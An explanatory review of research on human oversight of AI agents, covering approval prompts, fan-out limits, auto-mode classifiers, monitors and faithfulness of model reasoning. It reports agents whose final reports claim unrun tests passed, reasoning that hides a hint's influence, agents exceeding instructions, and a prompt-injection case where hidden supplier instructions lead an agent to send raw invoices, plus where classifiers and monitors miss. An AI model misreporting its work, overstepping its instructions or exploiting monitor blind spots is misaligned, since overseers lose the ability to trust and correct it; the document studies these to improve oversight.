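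If the finding holds, the value of expertise lies in the interpreter role. An administrator who knows that auditors may ask for `audit-exports`, and that two people on the laptop list left during a lawsuit, can put both facts into the request. But people may lose some of this knowledge as agents do more of the work. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites an experiment in which coding agents helped people complete a first task, but those people understood the code less well. They lost most of their advantage when they had to extend the code without the agent. Twelve of the 21 respondents in *Hedwig* named a weakening grasp of their own code as a leading concern.

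### How often people build in a check

Many agents run inside automated workflows, whose designers decide in advance whether anyone will see an action before it happens. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) examined 6,003 workflows that users had published for n8n, a platform for linking applications with little or no programming. A typical workflow reads incoming email, has a language model classify each message and draft a reply, and then files the draft.

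Tang and colleagues traced the paths from each language model to an outside action, such as sending a message or writing to a database, and looked for a human check along the way. They found one in 167 workflows (2.78%). In 2,509 workflows (41.8%), the output passed through an automatic step, such as a rule or a format check, before the action, and in 1,592 (26.5%) it went straight to the action. Most of the remaining workflows had no path to an outside action, so there was nothing for a person to check. Among the 4,268 workflows that did have such a path, 3.9% had a human check.

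The count could be too high or too low. It could be too high because a workflow qualified if even one of its paths had a check. It could be too low because the researchers accepted only explicit signs of approval, which would miss a workflow that saves an email as a draft for a person to send. Public designs are also often demonstrations, and a company may add checks before using one. The files contain only the designs, so they don't show what happened when the workflows ran.

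In Anthropic's API data, by contrast, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person in the loop, 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Both studies can be right, because a person may take part in a conversation with an agent without approving its next action. Anthropic also found that its classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, and treats its involvement figures as upper limits.

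Tang and colleagues describe a workflow that includes a fallback for when a reviewer doesn't respond. A language model improves a text, and the workflow sends it to a person for approval through Slack or email. The workflow publishes the text if that person approves it and blocks it if they reject it. If nobody answers in time, the request goes to a manager. An administrator could build the disk-space agent the same way, so that an unanswered request to delete a folder never counts as approval.

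### How many agents can one person direct?

Once an agent can work for a while alone, its user can start another. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measured how many agents people ran at once in Codex during a week in June 2026. About two thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran more than one at a time, and most of the others peaked at two. At OpenAI, 10.7% of users kept to one agent, and 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point. OpenAI's staff have cheap access and know the tools unusually well, so they are a poor guide to the average company today. But outside users are also giving agents bigger jobs. The share of individual users who sent at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026.

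Robotics researchers worked out a formula for this problem two decades ago. They call the number of robots that one person can operate at once *fan-out*:

`number of agents = neglect time / interaction time + 1`

Crandall (2009) defines neglect time as how long a vehicle can be expected to keep performing acceptably without its operator, and interaction time as the average time the operator must spend to restore or maintain that performance. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use the share of a person's time that one robot takes up to derive how many robots the person can direct, which is neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one. If an agent runs alone for 45 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, it takes up 5 minutes in every 50, or a tenth of the person's time, so the person can direct ten agents (45/5 + 1). If each agent needs 15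 minutes of attention, it takes up a quarter of the person's time, and the person can direct four (45/15 + 1).

Shortening the interaction can therefore help as much as making the agent more independent. Cutting the attention each agent needs from 15 minutes to 5 raises the number of agents one person can supervise from 4 to 10. Keeping the 15 minutes but tripling the unattended run from 45 minutes to 135 would have the same effect.

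In practice, one administrator can handle fewer agents, first because agents do not take turns needing attention. Suppose each of ten agents needs the administrator for a tenth of the time, at random. At any given moment, there is a 35% chance that none of them needs attention and a 26% chance that at least two do. The administrator is therefore idle for part of the day, and at other times agents have to wait.

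Switching between agents also takes time. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which robot to attend to, recalling its goals and problems, working out what to do, and giving the command. The first two parts take longer as robots are added. If an administrator needs 3 minutes to remember what an agent was doing before giving it 5 minutes of useful attention, the number of agents they can manage falls from ten to 45/8 + 1, or between six and seven.

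Delays can also occur when the person does not realise that a machine needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added waiting times to a simulation of one operator supervising several drones. The predicted number of drones the operator could handle fell by up to 67%, mostly because of lost situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what was happening. It still fell by 36% in a highly automated system where the operator dealt only with exceptions. The same percentages would reduce ten software agents to about three and six respectively, though nobody has shown that they apply to software.

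Neglect time is hard to estimate. Olsen and Wood found that simulated robots could run unaided for longer than people left them alone, because users stepped in early or set shorter goals that they trusted the robot to reach. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. In the paper's experiment, both of the commonly used older models overestimated fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage at once. The paper's own model predicts that actual fan-out falls further below its upper limit as the gap between the two times grows.

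The 45-minute run in the example is unusual. In Anthropic's data only about one turn in a thousand lasted that long, and turn length measures how long Claude kept working, not how good the work was. With the median turn of 45 seconds and 45 seconds to read the result, the formula gives two agents. The formula also assumes that later attention can repair any performance lost to neglect. That suits a robot that stops at a rock, but an agent that deletes the wrong folder in its third minute has done the damage long before the person checks on it.

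Better tools can somewhat increase the number of agents a person runs at once. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), an experiment with a tool for coordinating coding agents, participants ran an average of 3.25 agents at once, about one more than without the tool, and finished more work. Their sense of control did not change significantly. Laurynas Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, describes a colleague who can have seven agent terminals open at the same time. The arrangement works, but the terminals do not show how one agent's decision affects another's work. On a shared server, one agent might be compressing a folder that another is about to delete.

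One person can support many robotaxis when the cars need help only occasionally. Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If every car were on the road and each request took a minute, each car would have to drive for about 42 minutes between requests for the assistants to keep up, ignoring queues.

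A person who answers brief questions from many machines has little time to understand each situation. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet reports a case in Austin, Texas, in which a Waymo car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were out. Senator Markey's office investigated seven companies that use remote assistants. All seven claimed their cars would not follow dangerous advice, but the office reported that the Austin incident casts doubt on this.

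## What is left for human judgement when the agent also interprets the situation?

The remote assistant in Michigan had to answer a single question about a street in Texas, and the car's software had chosen the question. People who work with AI agents are often in a similar position. The agent gathers information, interprets it and delivers a conclusion, which the person must then act on or explain to someone else.

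The human interpreter works between the agent and other people. An administrator turns a purpose into limits the disk-space agent can follow by telling it to leave the legal department's folders alone. The administrator also has to give people results they can understand, question and act on, for example by explaining to a former employee's manager why `laptop-backups` should be deleted and asking whether anyone objects.

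### From a purpose to instructions

Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that it was hard to know how much detail an agent needs. One imagined asking for a program that plans a trip from X to Y with a break at T. An agent that took this literally would add T to the route as another point, but the developer wanted a setting for how long to stop there. Another found themselves specifying that the code should be in Python, though this seemed obvious to them. A third had watched an agent make an important technical decision in one part of a project and then, hours later, make a conflicting one in another part.

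*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes some ways round this. Some developers have the agent interview them about missing details before it starts. They also keep the plan in front of the agent throughout the run because, one said, agents were "great at executing, but pretty bad at preserving product direction over time". In the disk example, the agent might ask whether the company has to keep former employees' files, but the administrator would still have to know the answer or whom to ask.

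### From results to an explanation

Ranisch and Salloch (2026), in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, expect patients to look to physicians as "explainers or guarantors" of what AI systems recommend. They describe a hypothetical patient with pelvic pain whose case goes to a network of agents. One handles her symptoms and data from her wearable devices, others cover radiology, pathology and surgery, and another gives advice from her insurer.

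Suppose the network recommends an operation. The physician has to tell the patient what the agents found, what the alternatives are and how certain the diagnosis is. The patient may ask whether the advice would be different if she wanted children, or whether the insurer's agent influenced it. A physician who has seen only the network's summary can repeat it, but cannot answer either question or honestly vouch for the recommendation.

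Ranisch and Salloch also expect shared decisions to take more work, because doctor and patient will have to decide whether to entrust a task to the agents and what to do when the agents and the doctor disagree. This is a forecast, since researchers have tested only a few such networks in healthcare.

### Davidovic's argument about military agents

The physician has difficulty because much of the judging happened before the summary arrived. The ethicist Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that in war this can leave human judgement with almost no effect. A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. One of those steps, data fusion, combines reports from many sensors into one picture.

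In one of Davidovic's examples, a radar measures a vehicle at 45 miles per hour while a visual tracker puts it at 38. An older system needs a rule written for that pair of sensors. An agent built on a language model can consider the context, attribute the gap to delay and viewing angle, and report one vehicle. This is useful when the agent is right. But if there were two vehicles, the commander would see only one and might never learn that the readings had disagreed.

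The argument runs as follows:

1. *Initiative.* The agent decides whether it has enough evidence, which sensor to use next and when to consult a person. Even if developers write a rule about when to consult someone, a language model interprets the rule.
2. *Interpretation.* The agent gives meaning to ambiguous and conflicting reports, in a way that its users cannot easily inspect.
3. *Goal-directed behaviour.* The agent breaks a commander's order into sub-goals and reorders them as events unfold, so it also reinterprets what the commander intended.
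4. *Memory.* Records of past events change how the agent treats new ones. It might raise its threat estimate for a quiet area because a similar radar pattern once preceded an ambush. An onlooker cannot easily tell whether it had better information or made a mistake.
5. Together these features move two kinds of authority from people to the system: the authority to make morally and legally important choices, and the authority to form the beliefs behind them.
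6. International proposals on military AI call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". At a minimum, this means that somebody's judgement must be part of the ordinary explanation and justification of what happened.
7. The fused data are among the main reasons why a force strikes one target and not another.
8. When such an agent does the fusing, human judgement therefore drops out of the explanation in any substantial sense, and the requirement is not met, even if a person approves the strike.

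Davidovic applies this conclusion only to some agents, mainly those that do data fusion and battle management where lives are at stake. Davidovic argues from how such agents work and what armed forces say they plan, not from tests of a deployed system, and notes that there is no public evidence that Lattice, a battle-management platform made by Anduril, has a language model at its core.

### Three objections and Davidovic's replies

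Davidovic accepts that human judgement need not be present at every step, but argues that it can be too remote from the outcome to serve its purpose. This could be true of the judgement people exercise earlier, when they design and test the agent. If the agent sets its own sub-goals and changes them based on its memory, the developer's and the commander's intentions may both fail to explain why it presented a particular truck as a target.

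Davidovic takes seriously the objection that human supervision of the agent while it runs would be enough, but doubts that anyone could follow so many decisions without another AI system to filter them. The supervisor would then be judging whether the agents were performing as expected, not whether the truck was a lawful target. Davidovic leaves open whether that would be acceptable.

The remaining objection is that a person still makes the final decision. Davidovic answers with an analogy. A police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene of a murder and that the suspect owns the same type of gun as the killer, but leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor files the charge, but anyone who later asks why an innocent person faced trial will look first at what the officer left out. An administrator who approves the deletion of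 `laptop-backups` without learning that the agent never checked the last-access dates is in much the same position as the prosecutor.

The analogy supports the claim that selecting the evidence can matter more than signing the decision. It does not show that a machine's selection is worse, because the officer is a person and commanders have long relied on their staff's accounts of a situation. To distinguish the agent from the officer, Davidovic needs the further points about opacity and responsibility. A court can question the officer and punish a deliberate omission. Whether anyone can usefully question an agent depends on how reliable its explanations are.

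Step 8 also does not always follow from step 7. The fused data can be one main reason for a strike while the commander's judgement is another, for example if the commander refuses to act until a patrol has seen the truck. The conclusion is much stronger when the agent's picture is the only one available and there is no time to get another.

Davidovic considers a ban on these uses unrealistic. The paper recommends that governments stop treating human judgement as the central safeguard where it cannot work, because an approver in name only distracts from measures that could work. It calls for better testing and for some controls that no language model interprets. A fixed rule in the harness that blocks deletions in `audit-exports` would be a modest example.

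### How far the argument reaches beyond lethal force

The first five premises are not specific to weapons. The disk-space agent also decides what to look at, what counts as unused and when it has looked enough. The sixth comes from weapons policy, so anyone applying the argument in another field has to show that human judgement is required there and say what it is for. Davidovic lists four purposes people have in mind: safety, responsibility, human dignity and the stability of institutions.

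What is left for human judgement can depend on why a human is involved. Ranisch and Salloch suggest that if the aim of medicine is health, new arrangements between patients, physicians and agents may be acceptable when they produce results at least as good as before. This is reasonable if the physician is there for safety. It does less for a patient who wants someone to answer for the decision, because a higher success rate does not make anyone answerable.

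Access and time also matter. A physician can examine the patient again, reopen the scan or wait for another test, and the administrator can list last-access dates with one command. Both can check the situation without relying on the agent's interpretation if they think to, whereas a commander with hundreds of sensor feeds and little time mostly cannot. Davidovic's argument therefore applies to a hospital or a file server to the extent that the physician or administrator has lost the means, time or knowledge to check independently.

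### Do a model's stated reasons reflect what drove its answer?

The quickest way to find out why an agent recommended something is to ask it or read the reasoning it wrote along the way. Researchers can test such reasoning by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model mentions it. Young (2026) did this in *Lie to Me* with 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another said it came from a stolen answer key. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted it as influenced by the hint. A second model then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged that influence.

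Models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of the 10,276 such cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and model size was a weak predictor of it. Models acknowledged the hint in 79.4% of cases when it was the stolen answer key, but in only 35.5% when it was a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiment, on which Young's is based, found acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Judging the same 10,276 cases by a different method raised Young's overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. The figures are stronger evidence that omissions are common than they are of how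 often a current agent leaves something out.

When an agent interprets the situation, the gap between its reasoning and its final answer may matter more. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the influence, but only 28.6% of the answers did. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler explanation is that answers to multiple-choice questions are short and nobody asked for sources. Either way, a physician who sees only the recommendation would usually miss the influence, even when the model had mentioned it in its reasoning.

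A model's stated reason can also have no effect on its answer. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) describes a test for this. Experimenters take a step the model has written, replace the internal activity behind it with activity from a version in which the step has a different result, and check whether the final answer changes to match. In a comparison of two models, the stated steps affected the answer more reliably in the more capable one. In the weaker one, they stopped affecting it as the tasks got harder.

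Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, judge a model's explanation by whether it predicts what the model will do when someone changes the input. In one case, Gemma-3-27B described a short function, `randomNum(max, min)`, that multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. The misleading input names caused most of these errors, since Gemma was wrong in only one of 30 attempts when the experimenters renamed the inputs `a` and `b`.

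They also asked whether a model knows more about the causes of its own behaviour than an outsider does. They trained two small models, each on records of its own behaviour and the other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so there was no sign of privileged access. Earlier results conflict on this, and larger models may differ. Models trained to explain themselves in free text gave explanations that helped weak models predict the behaviour but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

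These findings are a reason to rerun the case with a changed detail rather than ask the agent to explain its recommendation. The physician could alter one test result and see whether the network still recommends surgery. The administrator could give the same list of folders, with a newer date on `laptop-backups`, to a copy of the agent that has read-only access. Both would have to repeat the run several times, because a model's output varies. These tests would show which facts the recommendation depends on, but not whether it should depend on them.

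### Plans and final reports

People who direct agents also rely on two other accounts, the plan beforehand and the report afterwards. Five of the 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent would do, so they could check the short plan instead of the code. One read the plan, objected to anything they disliked and ignored the rest of the run: "I don't care what it does in between."

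Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' plans and reports with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. The harness records these logs automatically, so they do not depend on the agent's account. In the 2,646 sessions with both a recoverable plan and a log, agents left an average of 27.7% of the planned steps undone. This is not necessarily a fault, because a plan can turn out to be wrong once work begins. Developers were no more likely to rewrite the agent's code later when the agent had strayed further from its plan.

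The final reports covered little of the work. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and on average a report referred to about one action in eleven. Any useful summary leaves most things out, but in some reports the agent also claimed results that the log did not support. In one, it wrote that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files and never run them.

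When an agent followed its plan, its report tended to match the log. The further it departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log. A developer who compares the plan with the report may therefore take their agreement as confirmation even when the agent did something else. The measure is coarse, since it sorts everything into six types of action and compares their order. It also covers only coding agents, mostly Claude Code.

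### What different remedies restore

*Access to the raw evidence* lets a person check the agent's interpretation against something the agent did not write. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend comparing an agent's summaries with its action logs. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that software should flag any claimed result that has no corresponding check in the log. This would catch the tests that never ran, but not the missing last-access dates in the disk example, because the log of that run is accurate and only someone who knows that such dates exist would notice the omission. The administrator needs to look at the server as well as the log to find it.

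More explanation from the agent is no substitute for human judgement. Mitchell and colleagues warn that explanations can be wrong, can lead a person to settle on a view too early and can increase misplaced trust. They propose asking the person questions such as "What evidence would change your mind?" at important moments.

*Recording a judgement before seeing the agent's* gives the person a view of their own to compare with the recommendation. People are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer before forming their own, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend this order partly for that reason. The practice also leaves a record of who thought what. The administrator, for example, could write down which of the three folders look disposable before opening the agent's proposal. This works only if the person has the evidence and still has the skill to judge it, and it takes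 time that the agent was supposed to save.

A system can also withhold a prediction when it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which clinicians judged three cases alone and then six with AI. For one group, the AI withheld its inaccurate predictions and notified the clinicians that it was deferring to them. This reduced the harm from their tendency to accept wrong suggestions, but it also led to more false negatives, so returning a case to human judgement does not guarantee a better answer.

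*An independent second analysis* provides another reading of the same evidence. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed. Developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* instead used disagreements between agents to find weak assumptions in a plan. The second practice is safer because two agents can make the same mistake. Suppose each agent misjudges one folder in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about the same folder only once in a hundred, but if both go wrong because neither checks when people last opened the files, they will agree on the wrong answer one time in ten.

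The second analysis also has to be done without seeing the first. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 published medical cases to eight models in 21 configurations, with and without a clinician's opinion. They told the models to do their own analysis in both conditions. The model's list of possible diagnoses shared at least three items with the clinician's in 65.8% of runs without the opinion and 93.5% with it. When the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it less often, by 5.4 percentage points on average and by 29.8 for GPT-4o, an older model. A physician who types in a suspicion and then reads it in the reply may be seeing their own opinion repeated, not independent support for it.

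Expert input also helped when the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis. The models then included that diagnosis more often, by an average of 20.4 points, though Lopez and colleagues could not tell whether the models had reasoned better or copied the list. This suggests an order of work that keeps both benefits. The physician records a view, the agent analyses the case without seeing that view, and the two exchange reasons only after somebody has compared their conclusions.

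In Davidovic's sensor example, the easiest of these remedies would be to display both speeds beside the merged vehicle, with a note that the agent had combined them. A commander could then send a drone to look. But with hundreds of sensors there may be thousands of such notes, and the commander would have time to follow up only a few.

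## Can a person catch an agent's mistakes by approving or watching its actions?

Many safeguards for AI agents depend on a person to approve an action or watch it happen. Factories and airlines used the same safeguard long before AI agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that this safeguard can weaken as automation improves, because people lose the practice and knowledge they need to check the automation.

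### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants where a computer handled normal operation. Designers left the operator to check that the computer was working and to take over when it was not.

Taking over a process is hard for someone who has only been watching it. A beginner overshoots and corrects where an experienced operator would move the process smoothly to a new level, and a former expert who has spent months monitoring may be a beginner again. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for what the process was doing, but nobody has that time in an emergency. Because people take over when something has gone wrong, they also need more skill than usual.

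Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. A plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Requiring operators to keep a log is a poor remedy, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Checking a computer's decisions is also difficult. A company installs the computer because it decides better or faster than a person, so a person asked to confirm that its decisions are correct can judge only whether they look acceptable.

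An administrator who has let the disk-space agent clean the server for six months is in a similar position. They have had no reason to look through the folders, so they know less about them than they did in the first week. If the agent then proposes deleting `laptop-backups`, they have little to judge the proposal by except the agent's record of good deletions.

The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley studied this as the *out-of-the-loop* problem. People who move from doing a task to watching it lose situation awareness and respond worse when the automation fails. Slides published by the National Academies distinguish two causes. In *complacency*, people stop looking at the process, as when an administrator no longer opens the session. In *automation bias*, they follow the system's advice without looking at the data behind it, as when an administrator reads "unused for 22 months" and clicks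 yes.

The loss also depends on which part of the work the machine takes over. Wickens's model predicts that more automation helps while it works and hurts when it fails. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which Jamieson and Skraaning discuss, supported this trade-off. It was sharpest when the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. For the disk-space agent, that is the step from reporting on old folders to proposing which one to delete. Most of the experiments used students, which adds to Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about complex workplaces. Still, the results suggest that an administrator who chooses the folder will be better prepared for a mistake than one who only approves the agent's choice.

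### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of whether people catch dangerous commands at the approval prompt. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and a research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then compared the testers with auto mode, in which a classifier allows or blocks the agent's calls.

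The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The classifier alone blocked 800, and the testers alone stopped six. The rest of the table follows from these figures:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the classifier could veto a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is a little over half a percentage point more than the classifier alone and 76 points more than the person alone. The testers stopped only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, though the 5% represents just six commands.

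The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, whereas the classifier's rate did not change. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start, which could explain some of the drop.

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most prompts concern safe commands that a careful reader would also approve. Anthropic contrasts the 3% rejection rate for prompts with the 39% rate for plans that Claude presents. Users evidently do object when they have something substantial to judge, though they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they have spotted a danger.

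Many users skip some or all of the permission prompts. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts turned off. Some of the advance-approval rules allow any command that runs Python code, which can delete files as easily as a shell command can.

### What the experiment leaves open

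The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no projects of their own to lose. An administrator whose own server is at risk might read more carefully. But the dangerous commands inserted for the test did not arise from the work in progress and should have looked out of place. An agent's real mistakes often look like a sensible next step, which may make them harder to catch. The 13.6% could therefore understate how often people with something at stake catch mistakes, and overstate how often people catch subtle ones.

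The experiment also measured only one kind of mistake, which was letting unsafe commands through. Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the testers refused or the classifier blocked, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The company sells the product that came out ahead, but its advice is more cautious than its headline result. It still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems on which a business depends.

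Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded each one for harm and for whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. This is consistent with the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and people who approve commands by hand may be doing riskier work.

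People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved or refused actions one by one blocked 59.6% of this overreach and let through 94% of the actions the task required.

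They also distinguished between harmless and serious overreach. Of the 34 people who judged every action, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, because people can be glad of help they did not request. Yan's participants also had three advantages that a person approving shell commands all afternoon lacks: the prompts were in plain language, the session took about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the requests were overreach.

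### What the prompt leaves out

Even an attentive person can approve a harmful action if the approval prompt leaves out the information that would reveal the harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and file systems and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. The command `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

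A request can also look harmless because the harmful step came earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the tool and the recipient, so nothing in this request looks wrong. Similarly, an agent on the company's server might move `audit-exports` into a temporary folder to make room, and an hour later ask to empty that folder, which would delete the exports.

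Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about requests like these, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces:

- With a short description of the next action, they approved 55% of unsafe requests.
- With the exact details of the action, they approved 43.3%.
- With the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps added, they approved 32.5%.
- With the same facts organised around the result, they approved 24.2%. In the invoice case, this version stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer them to the auditor.

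Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. The final step, from 32.5% to 24.2%, could be due to chance. The median decision time rose from 16 seconds with the short description to 33 with the last interface, and approval of legitimate requests fell slightly, from 91.7% to 85.8%. When the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, organising the facts made no difference, and volunteers approved seven of 30 such requests whether they saw the log or the summary.

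The three experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but people stopped more bad requests where those requests were common and easier to understand:

| Experiment | What people judged | How common bad requests were | Bad requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commands in a coding session | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Short descriptions | Half | 45% |
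| Yan | Every action, in plain language | 7 in 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Actions with their history and result | Half | 75.8% |

Dangerous requests are rare in ordinary work, and Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk there. An administrator therefore should not count on reaching 75.8% just by installing a better prompt.

Looking at more evidence does not help if it is the wrong evidence. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* ran tests and inspected the agent's output, but they did not obtain the evidence that would have revealed a hidden fault. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied substantially, so they could not use their confidence to judge when to look further.

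### When a classifier becomes the approver

A classifier does not get tired, but it also makes mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of its classifier, a language model that received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the results because they might contain hostile instructions from a web page or a file.

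Calls that only read files skip the classifier, as do edits inside the project's folder. Every other call that no rule has already approved goes first to a quick filter, which Anthropic told to err towards blocking. Anything the filter flags goes to a slower second stage that reasons before it decides. On ordinary calls by Anthropic's staff, the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, the share of misses rose from 6.6% to 17% (about nine cases).

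The classifier is instructed to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. It should therefore block the deletion of `laptop-backups`, because the administrator said "Free at least 200 GB" but never named that folder. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, if the administrator had approved the deletion of `site-2023` ten minutes earlier, the classifier might take that as permission to delete the backups too.

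With a classifier in place, the administrator decides what it should treat as trusted or forbidden and handles the calls it cannot settle, instead of judging every call. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three calls in a row or 20 in one session. The administrator, who may not have looked at the run for hours, then has to judge an agent that has been blocked repeatedly. Bainbridge's operator had the same problem when the computer handed back control in an emergency.

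Bainbridge asked who notices when an alarm fails, and the same question applies to the classifier. Users notice when it blocks something safe, because the work stops or takes a detour, but they may not notice that it has allowed something dangerous until they find the damage. Most of the checking has to come from deliberate tests. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Tests like this measure the classifier's overall performance, but nobody reviews the individual calls it allows while an agent runs unattended.

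A second classifier would help with only some errors. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, prove that a monitor limited to a system's own record cannot always tell whether the system is still serving its goal. Suppose two runs leave identical records, but the company has a copy of the backups on tape in only one of them. The deletion is harmless in that run and a disaster in the other. Monitors that read only the record, however many there are, must give both runs the same verdict. Telling the runs apart requires checking the tape catalogue, which a program could do as well as a person.

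Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which files came from which sources and returns one of three verdicts: allowed, violation, or unknown when it lacks evidence. With one of the two models they tested, blocking both violations and unknowns reduced harmful results from 52 to six in 120 runs under attack. It also reduced legitimate tasks completed from 104 to 100 out of 120. They suggest sending the unknowns to a person, with a statement of what evidence is missing. For `laptop-backups`, the statement might be that the monitor found no record of a second copy.

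### Are a person and an AI better together?

Li and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI systems together did better than people alone but, on average, worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. One reason is that people who check an AI's output sometimes miss its errors and sometimes replace correct answers with wrong ones.

The newer experiments on agents suggest that the result depends heavily on who makes the final decision. In Anthropic's experiment, giving both the tester and the classifier a veto would have stopped 943 dangerous commands. If the classifier had only advised, and the testers had decided as they did without it, they would have stopped 143 and approved 910. Seeing the classifier's advice would presumably have changed some decisions, but Yan's experiment gives reason to doubt that it would have changed enough.

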